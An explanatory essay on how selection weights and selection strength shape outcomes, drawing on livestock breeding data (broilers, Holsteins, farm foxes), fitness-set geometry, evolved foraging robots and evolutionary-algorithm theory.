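Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred publications on broilers (chickens raised for meat), turkeys, pigs and dairy cows. Broilers went from gaining 10 g a day in 1960 to 45 g in 1996, and most of that increase was genetic. Some of the comparisons they report are stark:

| Comparison | Selected for production | Comparison line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turkeys: deaths in an outbreak of erysipelas, a bacterial disease | 11.8% | 1.6% |
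| Turkeys: deaths after infection with Newcastle disease virus | 32.5% | 15.8% |
| Broilers: deaths by 42 days of age | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Broilers: abnormal cartilage in the shin bone | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Boars: weakness in the rear legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |

The broiler figures compare a commercial strain from 1991 with a line kept without selection since 1957. The two came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the whole gap. The turkey and boar comparisons used unselected control lines, so they are better evidence. Male turkeys also became so heavy that they injured the hens during mating, and breeders of the heaviest lines switched entirely to artificial insemination.

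Breeders who selected birds for high body weight apparently also got birds that no longer stopped eating when they had had enough. When researchers force-fed newly hatched chicks, those from a line bred for low weight could take 150% more than they ate voluntarily. Chicks from a line bred for high weight could take no more, because they were already eating as much as their guts could hold. Damage to the part of the brain that controls hunger made the light birds obese but had no such effect on the heavy ones.

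The evidence is less consistent for pigs and cows. In another pig experiment, five generations of selection for growth had no significant effect on the soundness of the front legs. The dairy experiment with the largest effect had just 20 cows, the fewest of any. Cows selected for milk took 217 days to conceive after calving, and the others took 74. An experiment with 1,056 Jerseys found 110 days against 99, and one with 625 Holsteins found no significant difference. Rauw and colleagues suggest that broilers suffered most because breeders selected them hard, over many short generations, and almost entirely for body weight. That fits the worked example, in which health falls fastest when it counts for nothing in the selection. But their review set out to collect undesirable effects, so it can't be used to estimate how often selection produces them. *Unintended consequences of selection for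 increased production* (Van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) still found that health and welfare often suffer, particularly in intensive farming.

### How Holsteins lost fertility and regained it

Between 1964 and 2004, the average American Holstein's yearly milk yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg, and cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. Feeding, housing and farm work also changed over that period, but Ma and colleagues had an unusually good control. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota has kept one herd of Holsteins without selection and another selected for milk, both under the same conditions. Milk yield and fertility followed the national trend in the selected herd and stayed the same in the unselected one. This is strong evidence that selection for milk caused the decline in fertility.

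The genetic mechanism is less clear. Ma and colleagues compared the effects of thousands of DNA markers on milk yield with their effects on daughter pregnancy rate, the share of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. Across the genome the correlation was −0.27. In regions that selection had changed, it was −0.30 near known fertility genes and −0.21 away from them. They conclude that some genes affected both traits, and that selection for milk also spread variants that harm fertility because they lay close to variants that raise milk yield. But the difference is modest, and fertility genes that influence milk yield could also produce it.

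The decline was easy to miss. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate and a genetic correlation of −0.18 with protein yield. If protein yield has a heritability of 0.3, breeding from the top tenth of animals for yield lowers the pregnancy rate by only about 3% of a standard deviation per generation. Differences in management and luck hide a change of that size in any one herd. The United States had no genetic evaluation of daughter pregnancy rate until 2003, so for most of those forty years breeders couldn't select on it directly.

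Once breeders began selecting for fertility, the trend reversed. Genomic selection, which predicts an animal's merit from DNA markers and is especially useful for traits with low heritability, also helped. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) reports that the genetic trend in daughter pregnancy rate went from close to zero to large and favourable. Yearly genetic gain increased three- to fourfold for traits like fertility and lifespan, and by 50–100% for yield. Milk and fertility therefore improved together, as output and health do in the worked example once w exceeds 0.5. But the weights were not the only change, since genomic selection also made selection more accurate and generations shorter.

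Selection explains only part of the recovery in dairy cows' fertility, too. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that actual pregnancy rates have risen more steeply since 2000 than genetic merit has, and attributes this partly to better management, including programmes that time insemination precisely. But under identical management, genes made a clear difference. First-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic merit conceived after 165 days on average, compared with 195 days in the bottom quarter. Among older cows, the averages were 140 and 176 days.

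Even when two desirable traits are negatively correlated, some animals do well on both. Ma and colleagues describe 160 half-sisters, sired by one bull, that combined high milk production with high pregnancy rates and few calving problems. An index that gives weight to both milk production and fertility helps breeders find such families.

### The tame foxes

A Siberian experiment seemed to show by-products on a much larger scale. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes, using the tamest as parents. Later generations differed from ordinary farmed foxes in coat colour, breeding season, hormone levels and body shape as well as behaviour. Many biologists concluded that selecting for tameness alone can produce the traits that distinguish domestic animals from wild ones.

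Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). Belyaev's foxes descended from animals bred for decades on Canadian fur farms, and some of the supposed by-products, such as white patches, had appeared there before his experiment began.

Selection for tameness could still have made an existing trait more common, but so could chance in a small breeding population. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare tame foxes with unselected ones from the same founders, one trait at a time. The Minnesota herds allow this kind of comparison for milk and fertility. The foxes remain good evidence that selection can change behaviour quickly, but weaker evidence that tameness brings a set of other traits with it.

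### How much do wrong weights matter?

Research on selection indexes suggests that breeders' weights can be quite imprecise, even when a shift in w from 0.45 to 0.55 decides whether health rises or falls. In *The effect of errors in the economic weights*, Vandepitte and Hazel (1977) tested an index for pig breeding in which each trait's weight was the extra profit expected from one unit of improvement. They altered one weight at a time by up to 50% in either direction and calculated that the breeder would never lose more than 0.9% of the real economic gain.

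Larger errors in the weights reduced the real gain more. When Vandepitte and Hazel reversed the sign of the weight on daily growth, the loss was about 20%, and for feed efficiency it was 76%. When they changed all the weights at random, the average loss stayed below 2.6% if the typical error was half the weight, but reached roughly 15% if the error was as large as the weight itself. Underestimating a trait's value usually did more harm than overestimating it. Errors affected the predicted gain much more than the real gain. For example, halving the weight on feed efficiency lowered the predicted gain by 23% but hardly changed the real gain. Vandepitte and Hazel warn against generalizing from their one set of pigs.

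Their result and the worked example are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a unit of health is worth half a unit of output, so that the correct w is 0.5. Moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 loses 0.05 units of output and gains 0.10 units of health, which are worth exactly the same. For a breeder who knows every animal's genetic merit and always keeps the same share of animals, an exact calculation shows that the total gain at either weight is only 0.2% below the maximum. Near the correct weight, the loss in total merit grows with the square of the error, so small errors reduce it very little. The change in health is zero at the correct weight and grows in direct proportion to the error, so even a small error determines whether health rises or falls. A larger error, with w at 0.25, reduces total merit by about 4%, while health falls by 0.25 units per generation.

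In the Dutch national pig breeding scheme, too, false economic weights had little effect on the total economic response, but the contributions of individual traits varied considerably (Brascamp, *Sensitivity of overall economic gain and correlated responses to variation in economic weights*).

The robustness of an index is therefore reassuring only if the designers' goal is the weighted total. A breeder who also wants health never to decline gets no such assurance, even if her economic weights are correct. If a unit of health is worth only 0.4 units of output in profit, the most profitable index reduces health in every generation.

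A breeder can instead choose the changes she wants and work backwards to the weights. Where people can't agree on a single set of weights, *Selection index for desired gains* (1980) suggests comparing how each trait is expected to respond under different sets before choosing one. In the worked example, a breeder who insists that health must not fall would set w at 0.5 or higher, whatever the market value of health.

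This depends on knowing G, and Rauw and colleagues caution that estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise and differ between populations. If the true covariance is −0.6 rather than −0.5, a breeder who sets w at 0.55 will expect health to rise by 0.05 units per generation, but it will fall by 0.05. Once the decline shows in her records, reversing the genetic trend in commercial herds may take another five to ten years.

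## When does a small change in the balance of rewards reverse the outcome?

Moving the weight on health from 0.45 to 0.55 changed the example herd only gradually. Sometimes an equally small shift changes the best animal a breeder could produce from one with all output and no health to one with all health and no output. Whether this happens depends mainly on the shape of the trade-off curve, the set of best attainable combinations of two traits when more of one means less of the other.

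### Levins's fitness sets

The ecologist Richard Levins introduced a way to draw these curves in 1962 to explain why some species are generalists and others specialists. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) describes a species whose members divide their lives between two habitats. Each possible type of organism does best under one condition, such as a certain temperature, and its fitness falls off on either side. Levins plots each type as a point whose coordinates are its fitness in the first habitat, W₁, and in the second, W₂. The attainable points make up the fitness set, whose outer edge is a trade-off curve.

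If the organisms spend a share w of their time in the first habitat, a type's rate of increase is:

wW₁ + (1 − w)W₂

Types with the same rate of increase lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. Selection favours the type where the highest of these lines touches the set. If the edge of the set bulges outwards, the line touches it somewhere in the middle, and the best type shifts gradually as w changes. If the edge curves inwards, the line touches only at one end, so the best type is a specialist in the more common habitat. When the two habitats are about equally common, a tiny change in w moves the best type from one end to the other.

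According to Levins, the edge bulges when the habitats are similar compared with what one organism can tolerate, and sags as they become more different. Suppose each type's fitness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 °C. In an even mix of two habitats, the type suited to the temperature halfway between them does best if the habitats differ by 10 °C or less. If they differ by more, a type suited to a temperature closer to one of the habitats does better.

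Levins's formula is also a fitness measure with two weighted terms, so the same geometry applies when engineers add up weighted scores. The software guide *Optimization Toolbox* (2005) describes the weights as setting the slope of a line that moves until it touches the boundary of attainable results. Where that boundary curves inward, no choice of weights will find the solutions on the inward curve. Das and Dennis had analysed this drawback in 1997, as well as the problem that evenly spaced weights may produce very unevenly spaced designs.

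### A jump at equal weights

Both drawbacks appear in a small example. Two traits, x and y, each range from 0 to 1, and the best attainable combinations satisfy:

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

The designer scores each candidate by wx + (1 − w)y. The curve bulges if p is above 1, is straight if p equals 1, and sags if p is below 1.

| p | Shape | Best x when w = 0.49 | Best x when w = 0.51 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
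| 2 | bulging | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 1.1 | slightly bulging | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 1.01 | almost straight | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1/2 | sagging | 0 | 1 |

On a bulging curve, the best design has:

x/y = (w/(1 − w))^(1/(p − 1))

With w at 0.49, the fraction w/(1 − w) is about 0.96. If p is 2, the exponent is 1 and the best design has nearly equal amounts of both traits. If p is 1.01, the exponent is 100, and 0.96 to the 100th power is only about 0.02, so the best design has about 2% as much of one trait as of the other. An almost straight curve therefore behaves much like a sagging one, although in principle the best design still changes smoothly as w changes.

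When p is 1/2, the square roots of the two traits must add up to 1, so a balanced design has only 0.25 of each and scores 0.25 whatever the weights are. The design with all x scores w and the one with all y scores 1 − w, so the better of the two always scores at least 0.5. As w passes 0.5, the best design switches directly from all y to all x.

### Why history can decide the result

The best design may jump, but a population that changes by small mutations may not follow it. Suppose p is 1/2 and every member of the population has all y and no x. Writing s for the square root of x, the score of a design on the curve is:

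(1 − w) − 2(1 − w)s + s²

The first term is the score of the original design, the second is mostly the y that a mutant gives up, and the third is small while s is small. With w at 0.51, the original design scores 0.49. A mutant with x = 0.01 keeps only 0.81 of y and scores about 0.40, so selection removes it. Scores keep falling until x reaches 0.24 and do not return to 0.49 until x is about 0.96. The original all-y design is therefore a local peak, meaning that it scores higher than similar designs but lower than a more distant one, in this case the all-x design, which would score 0.51.

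Raising the weight w reduces the amount of x a mutant needs to do better than the original. In this example, it needs more than 4(1 − w)², which is 0.04 at a weight of 0.9. If mutations never add more than 0.04 of the missing trait, a population that starts with all y stays there until w passes 0.9, long after all x has become the better design. After switching, it won't switch back until w falls below 0.1. At any weight between 0.1 and 0.9, the population can remain at either end, depending on where it started, so a designer who raises the weight too far and then restores the old value will not get the old design back.

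The first step away from either end of this curve loses far more of one quantity than it gains of the other, so both ends remain local peaks at every weight between 0 and 1. On a curve that sags more gently, a strong enough weight removes the trap. For example, if the first small gain in x means losing twice as much y, all y stops being a local peak when w exceeds two thirds.

*The Evolution of Resource Specialization through Frequency-Dependent and Frequency-Independent Mechanisms* (Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz, 2006) uses the same family of curves to model a consumer that eats two kinds of prey. One trait that can evolve in the model is how efficiently the consumer turns each prey into offspring. On a bulging curve, the population becomes a generalist from any starting point. On a sagging curve, selection drives it away from the generalist, and the starting point determines which specialist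 evolves.

They got a different result when the trade-off was between a consumer's chances of catching two kinds of prey. A population that is good at catching one kind makes that kind scarce, so mutants that are better at catching the other have more to eat. This can pull the population towards the generalist even on a sagging curve. The population may then split into two specialists that live side by side. If the curve sags very deeply, though, only populations that are already fairly good at catching both prey move towards the middle.

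Levins's method leaves this out because it gives each type a fixed fitness, whatever the rest of the population is doing. Most evolutionary algorithms score candidates the same way. A programmer can imitate the consumer's situation by lowering a candidate's score when many others resemble it, which helps keep both kinds of specialist.

### Hamilton's rule and the foraging robots

A robot that collects food can keep it or give it away. This is a trade-off on a straight line (p = 1), since every item that it gives away is one less for itself. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out which way selection pushes in such cases. A helping behaviour spreads when:

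rb > c

Here c is how much the helper loses, b is how much the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more genetically alike they are than two random members of the population. If r is 0.5 and b is 1, helping spreads when c is 0.49 and dies out when c is 0.51.

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule in simulated robots. Eight robots shared an arena with eight food items and scored by pushing the items to a white wall. Each robot had a small neural network controlled by 33 genes. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept the reward c for an item or gave it up so that the other seven could divide a benefit b equally.

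The researchers set relatedness by varying the number of clones in each group of eight robots. Relatedness was 0 in groups chosen at random, 1 in groups made up entirely of clones, and about 0.75 in groups of seven clones and one outsider. Other mixtures gave about 0.5 and 0.25. The researchers tested each of these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit, including 0.01, 0.25 and 0.75. They did not use a ratio of zero, because unrelated robots would then have gained nothing by foraging. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 200 groups for 500 generations.

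At first, the robots shared about half of the food they collected. By the end, they shared almost none where relatedness was below the cost-benefit ratio and almost all of it where relatedness was above. In the four combinations where the two were equal, average sharing did not differ significantly from one half, but populations had drifted in different directions. A standardized measure of the variation between populations was 0.204 in those combinations, compared with 0.018 where relatedness was above the ratio and 0.015 where it was below.

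The threshold was where Hamilton's rule predicts, but the experiment can't show how abrupt the change was. It tested levels of relatedness about 0.25 apart, so it didn't test a change as small as moving a weight from 0.49 to 0.51. Sharing was also closer to all or nothing in populations further from the threshold. Near the threshold, selection is weak and mutation keeps reintroducing the less successful behaviour, so the change is probably steep but continuous.

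With a straight trade-off, each small step towards the better end also improves a robot's prospects, so populations that began in the middle could evolve towards either end. According to the theory, reversing the payoffs halfway through would have reversed sharing as well.

The robots' genetics violated two assumptions of the simplest versions of the theory, that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. More than 40% of the mutations that Waibel and colleagues tested changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases the effect of a mutation depended on another gene. Hamilton's rule still predicted the outcome. But the researchers had made an important simplification by keeping the value of a shared item the same however many other robots shared.

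Robots in other simulations also helped relatives more than non-relatives. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that robots paired with clones of themselves evolved to help each other. In all ten simulations with unrelated partners, the robots helped less often than they would have by chance, which means they actively avoided helping. These simulations covered only the two extremes of relatedness, so they don't test where the threshold lies.

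### The penalty that stopped the walkers

Jeffrey Ventrella, a programmer, evolved simulated creatures whose bodies and movements could both change. He kept the reward for covering ground constant and varied the rewards and penalties for what they did with their heads. With neither a reward nor a penalty for the head, some populations swung it wildly to shift their balance or used it as an extra foot. With a suitable penalty for rapid head movement, the creatures evolved to hold their heads steady with the rest of their bodies. When he set the penalty too high, the population evolved to stay still, because a creature can't walk without moving its head at least a little.

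A simple score shows how this can happen:

score = distance − k × head movement

If a creature's head moves half a unit for every metre it walks, and k is the penalty per unit of head movement, each metre adds 1 − 0.5k to its score. When k is 1.9, each metre adds 0.05 and the creature should walk as far as it can, but raising k to 2.1 makes each metre subtract 0.05, so it should stand still.

The threshold depends on how well the creatures already walk. A steadier gait, with 0.4 units of head movement per metre, stays worthwhile until k reaches 2.5. A designer who starts with a low penalty and raises it slowly may therefore get good walkers at a setting that would have made the first generation stop moving. Once a population has stopped, it has no gait to improve, and a clumsy first step scores worse than standing still. Ventrella had to adjust his weights several times before he got satisfactory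 results. He didn't measure the threshold, so we know from his walkers that the reversal happens but not how narrow the margin is.

### When success depends on what others do

Under Hamilton's rule, the outcome reverses when the payoffs cross a threshold. When the payoffs depend on what others are doing, there is also a threshold in the make-up of the population. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes another experiment by Waibel, Floreano and Keller, in which robots could push small tokens alone but needed help to move large ones. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to cooperate on the large ones.

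A game with made-up payoffs illustrates the difficulty. Two robots meet at random, and each goes for either a small token or a large one. A robot that goes for the small token earns 2 whatever its partner does. If both go for the large token, each earns 3, but a robot that goes for it alone earns nothing. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by matching the other.

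If a share q of the population goes for large tokens, a robot that does so expects to earn 3q, which is more than the 2 it would earn otherwise only when q is above two thirds. Large-token robots take over above that share and disappear below it, and both outcomes are stable. Suppose 65% of the population goes for large tokens. With a reward of 3, the threshold is 67%, so cooperation collapses. Raising the reward to 3.2 lowers the threshold to 62.5%, and cooperation takes over.

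The same change makes no difference to a population in which 90% already cooperate, since that share is well above the threshold at either reward. It also makes no difference when nobody cooperates, because the first robot to try a large token finds no partner and earns nothing, however large the reward is.

Relatedness can solve this problem. If a robot's partner is a clone with probability r, the first cooperator earns 3r on average. Cooperation can spread from a single mutant when r exceeds two thirds. This may partly explain why related robots learned to move large tokens, though their real payoffs were more complicated.

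### When the outcome is not fragile

Most small changes in weights don't reverse the outcome. On the bulging curve with p = 2, moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 changes each trait by about 4%. Even on the sagging curve, the best design is still all x when w moves from 0.70 to 0.72. Robots with a relatedness of 0.75 and a cost-benefit ratio of 0.25 are far enough from Hamilton's threshold that a slightly higher cost should hardly affect how much they share.

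It is hard to tell how often real trade-off curves sag, because their shape is hard to measure. Rueffler and colleagues cite studies of foraging traits that tend to find sagging curves, but they add that biologists had only recently developed better methods for inferring the shape from data. A designer who knows nothing about the curve has no good reason to assume that it bulges.

A jump in the design may also cause little loss in the weighted total. Suppose the correct weight on x in the example is 0.49 and the designer uses 0.51 by mistake. She gets all x, which is worth 0.49 by the correct weights, instead of all y, which is worth 0.51, so she loses only 4% of the total. The losses in Vandepitte and Hazel's pig index are similarly small. But if the designer wants a reasonable amount of both traits, adjusting the weights won't help, because adding the traits together leaves her with none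 of one of them at either weight.

### What designers can do about it

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, say that nobody can derive a fitness function from a description of the desired result, so most people use trial and error. They warn that every additional term makes the weights harder to choose and may add more local peaks. In their experiment, a robot had to cross a dark area to switch on a lamp and then stay near the light. They scored only the share of time it spent under the lit lamp, with no separate rewards for finding the switch or avoiding walls, so they had no weights to balance. But a robot that finds the switch and never reaches the lamp scores zero, the same as one that never moves.

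A designer who needs several traits can set a minimum for some of them and maximize another. On the sagging curve with p = 1/2, requiring y to be at least 0.25 gives a best x of 0.25. Raising the minimum to 0.27 lowers the best x to about 0.23, so a small change in the minimum makes a small change in the design. A population that starts with all y also improves at every step, because the score counts only x until y falls to the minimum. *Optimization Toolbox* recommends this method to avoid some of the problems with weighted sums.

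But someone has to choose a minimum that candidates can reach. If the whole population starts with all x, a strict minimum for y rejects every candidate and leaves no parents. The program can avoid this by first comparing candidates on how far they fall short of the minimum. Selection also tends to push y down to the minimum, so if the test overstates y even slightly, the real value will be too low.

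Multiplying the traits instead of adding them is another way to keep both. If the score is x^w × y^(1 − w), the best x is w^(1/p) on any of the example's curves. With p at 1/2, raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the best x only from 0.24 to 0.26. Levins used such a product for environments that change over time, where growth multiplies across generations and a type that fails completely in one environment dies out. But a product gives a score of zero to any candidate that lacks one of the traits, so an entire first generation may score zero.

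On a sagging curve, the compromise also has only about a quarter of each trait, while a population split evenly between the two specialists averages half of each. Levins found that this kind of mixture does best when the habitats differ greatly and conditions vary over time. If the designer's goal allows two products, she may do better to breed two specialized lines.

Multi-objective selection lets the designer see the available trade-offs before she chooses a compromise. The program discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every trait and better on at least one. Every design on the example's trade-off curve passes this test, including those that no weighted sum would select.

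This works well with two traits but much less well with ten. If the traits vary independently, a random candidate beats another on both of two traits a quarter of the time, but on all of ten traits only about once in a thousand. Almost every candidate then survives, and selection has little effect. *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Giagkiozis and Fleming, 2015) analyses the main alternative, which divides the problem into many single-score problems whose solutions together approximate the curve. Weighted sums would again find only the two ends of a sagging curve, but a score based on each candidate's weakest trait can also find the middle.

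In animal breeding, mating animals from opposite ends of the curve mixes their genes and may produce offspring that do poorly on both traits. To keep the whole curve, breeders would have to maintain separate lines, each large enough to avoid inbreeding.

Finally, a designer can test a range of weights before choosing one. If she starts some trial runs from each end of the curve, she will also learn whether the outcome depends on the starting point. She can work fairly safely within a range of weights where the outcome stays nearly the same wherever the runs start. But if the curve sags, she will reach only its two ends, however closely she spaces the weights, so the tests can warn her of a jump but can't produce a compromise.

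Sweeps also take a lot of time. Waibel and colleagues evolved 500 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations and gave every group ten one-minute trials per generation. They used simulations because this would have taken 500 million minutes, or about 950 years, of robot time. A poultry breeder who gets roughly one generation a year can't do anything similar with live hens. She could simulate a flock to find the threshold for that flock at the simulated selection intensity, but the threshold in her real barn may lie on the other side of the reward weighting she chose.

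## Why can stronger or more direct selection miss the goal?

Breeding from the top tenth of a flock instead of the top half more than doubles the gain in the next generation. But if the farmer measures the same number of animals each generation, it can also more than halve the long-run total gain. Scoring candidates by how close they already are to the goal can backfire too, because the intermediate designs that lead to a good one may look nothing like it.

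### Robertson's limit

A breeder who keeps few parents loses useful gene variants by chance. Suppose a useful variant makes up 5% of the copies of some gene in a flock. A single breeding pair carries four copies of that gene, so the chance that none of them is the useful variant is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Once the variant is gone, selection can't bring it back.

Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, calculated what such losses cost in the long run. N parents carry 2N copies of each gene, and random sampling of those copies removes an average of 1/(2N) of the genetic variance in each generation. The response to selection is proportional to that variance. If the first generation gains R, the second gains R × (1 − 1/2N), the third gains R × (1 − 1/2N)², and so on. The whole series adds up to:

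total response = 2N × R

Lecture notes from ICTS (2024), an Indian research centre, derive the formula the same way for a trait affected by very many genes, each with a very small effect. Since R is proportional to the selection intensity i, the total response is proportional to N × i.

A breeder who measures T animals and keeps a share p of them has N = T × p parents. If the trait follows a bell curve, i equals z/p, where z is the height of the curve at the cut-off point. The share p cancels out:

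N × i = T × z

A bell curve is highest in the middle, so the total response is greatest when the breeder keeps half of the animals. The table gives the formula's results for a breeder who measures 100 animals in each generation, with a starting heritability of 0.3. Gains are in standard deviations of the trait.

| | Keep 10 | Keep 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N × i | 17.5 | 39.9 |
| Gain after 1 generation | 0.5 | 0.2 |
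| Gain after 10 generations | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Gain after 50 generations | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Gain after 100 generations | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Final gain | 10.5 | 23.9 |

Keeping 50 gives about 2.3 times the final gain, but it takes more than 50 generations to overtake keeping 10. A poultry breeder with one generation a year could reasonably prefer to keep 10 for the faster early gain.

The factor of 2.3 is also close to a worst case, because the formula holds only while N × i is small. In a large programme, selection fixes most of the useful variants whatever share the breeder keeps, and the gains run out because there is little left to select. In a hypothetical population that Robertson analysed, once the breeder measured 50 animals per generation, the share kept hardly affected the final gain. Rare recessive genes, whose effect shows only in animals with two copies, can push the total gain well above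 2N × R.

Researchers later tested the theory by selecting fruit flies for bristle number over 50 generations, with 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents. For the same number of flies measured, weaker selection gave the larger total response, as predicted. But the share of flies kept as parents mattered much less than the number measured, and the theory fit the results poorly overall, apparently because a few genes with large effects produced much of the response. Robertson had also suggested that a breeder could shrink the programme once the useful variants had become common. When the researchers cut the number of parents after 16 generations, the smaller lines immediately fell behind. The theory fits better across the wider collection of experiments in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait*, where the responses after 50 generations lie just below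 Robertson's prediction.

Selecting whole families also reduces the long-run gain. Robertson compared several breeding programmes for fruit flies using a version of N × i that allows for the accuracy of each method. Choosing the best 20 of 100 flies by their own bristles gave a value of 31. Choosing the best 2 of 10 half-sibling families gave 9, even though it required measuring twice as many flies. Muir's hens improved quickly under family selection because it took into account the harm that hens did to one another, which Robertson's theory leaves out, but a breeder who copies Muir still gives up some of the eventual gain.

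### When copying errors outpace selection

Robertson's theory includes only the variation a population starts with. Mutation adds more, but it also damages good designs, so selection has to be strong enough to counteract the damage.

The effect is easiest to calculate for an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are strings of n bits. Such algorithms commonly copy a string and flip each bit with probability 1/n. The chance that a copy contains no errors is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. If the algorithm discards all parents after each generation, it needs more than e, or about 2.7, offspring per parent. Otherwise, the best strings disappear faster than it can copy them.

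Theorists measure the damage by how the search time grows with the length of the string. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the length, such as n² for a string of length n, so doubling the length multiplies the time by a constant. Exponential time grows so fast that longer strings soon become impossible to search in practice. According to *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (2019), a program with 100 parents takes exponential time if it makes clearly fewer than 272 offspring. With clearly more than 272, it takes polynomial time, provided the number of offspring is also large enough for the length of the string.

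A program with a single parent needs many more offspring per parent, because it can lose its only good string in one unlucky generation. Such a program, called a (1,λ) algorithm, makes λ offspring, keeps the best and discards the parent. *Self-adjusting Population Sizes for Non-elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt, 2023) describes a threshold that Rowe and Sudholt proved for a very simple task, in which the score is the number of 1s in the string. Near the target, the probability that all λ offspring are worse than the parent is about 0.632^λ. The search takes polynomial time if λ is large enough to bring this probability down to 1/n, where n is the string's length, and exponential time if λ is clearly smaller. For a string of 1,000 bits, the threshold is about 15 offspring.

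The theorem describes what happens as strings get longer, so it doesn't imply a sudden failure at 14 offspring. A rough calculation for 1,000 bits suggests that serious trouble begins with fewer offspring than that. With ten offspring, losses and gains balance when about three bits are wrong, and chance soon corrects those. With five, they balance at more than 40 wrong bits, and the program will practically never reach the target.

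Letting the program set λ for itself can help, but it can also fail if λ rises too slowly after failures. Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt studied a rule that lowers λ after each improvement and raises it after each failure. A larger constant, s, makes λ rise more slowly, and λ stays level when one generation in s + 1 succeeds. They proved that the program is fast when s is below 1 and takes exponential time when s is 18 or more. In their experiments, the switch from fast to slow came at an s of about 3.4. The traditional version of the rule aims for one success in five, which means an s of 4, so it falls in the slow range. Improvements are easy to find early in a run, so the rule keeps cutting λ until the program has too few offspring to hold on to its gains and gets stuck far from the target.

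In these examples, more offspring per parent means stronger selection, which helps. Lehre and Yao (2010), in *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, constructed a problem in which selection can also be too strong. Their program ranks the candidates and gives the best one an average of η copies, with η between 1 and 2. It then flips each bit with probability χ/n. The score is the number of 1s before the first 0.

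A string whose leading 1s make up a share x of its length keeps all of them with a probability of about e^(−χx). The best strings can replace themselves only while η × e^(−χx) is at least 1, so the population stops advancing when:

x = ln(η)/χ

The target lies off this path. The program can find it only from strings in which the leading 1s make up about a fraction σ of the string and the bits just after them don't include too many 1s. From there, a rare mutation has to flip the first few bits to 0 at once. The population must therefore settle at x = σ and stay there until this mutation occurs, which requires η = e^(χσ).

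If σ is 1/2 and χ is 0.5, the right selection strength η is about 1.28. With an η of 1.2, the population stalls at 36% of the string and almost certainly needs exponential time. Any fixed shortfall below 1.28, however small, also almost certainly leads to exponential time. When η exceeds about 1.57, selection carries most of the population past the right place, and the expected time is again exponential. Lehre and Yao did not analyse values between 1.28 and 1.57, so their theorem establishes a sharp threshold only for selection that is too weak.

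A designer can make up for overly strong selection by raising the mutation rate. If η is 1.6, a χ of 0.94 restores the balance. But the right combination depends on σ, which she can know only if she already knows where the target is. Lehre and Yao designed the problem to have this property, so their proof doesn't show how often real problems have it.

### Survival of the flattest

A higher mutation rate can also change which design wins. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, use a model with two types. The fast type leaves 3 offspring and the slow type leaves 2, but errors hit the fast type twice as often. If mutation alters a share m of the slow type's offspring, it alters 2m of the fast type's. The number of offspring that still belong to their parent's type is:

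| m | Fast type: 3 × (1 − 2m) | Slow type: 2 × (1 − m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

When m is above 0.25, called the error threshold, the fast type can't maintain itself against the slow one. The fast type declines gradually as m approaches this threshold, because its mutants become the slow type. It makes up 60% of the population when m is 0.10, 20% when m is 0.20, and none at 0.25. The population survives until m reaches 0.5, when even the slow type leaves only one intact offspring.

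Stronger selection raises the threshold. If a designer rewards speed more heavily, so that the fast type leaves 4 offspring instead of 3, that type can persist until m reaches one third. A designer who raises the mutation rate to speed up the search, without also strengthening selection, may lose the fast design she wanted.

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Claus Wilke and his colleagues tested this idea on computer programs that copy themselves. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors under the same conditions, except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low mutation rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower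 program won once the rate was high enough.

Caltech, where Wilke worked, describes the fast programs as sitting on a high, narrow peak and the slow ones on a lower, broader one. A mutation easily knocks a program off the narrow peak, but most mutants of a program on the broad peak still copy well. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

The result is strong evidence for a reversal in pairs that already differed greatly in speed, but it doesn't show that tolerant types usually win. In another computer model, from *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* (a quasispecies is the cloud of mutants around a successful type), flat types competed with steep ones that copied at a similar overall rate. The flat types won only once, against a steep type that was already very close to its error threshold. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population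 Size* reports that population size matters too, so a mutation rate that is safe in a small trial may not be safe at full scale, or the reverse.

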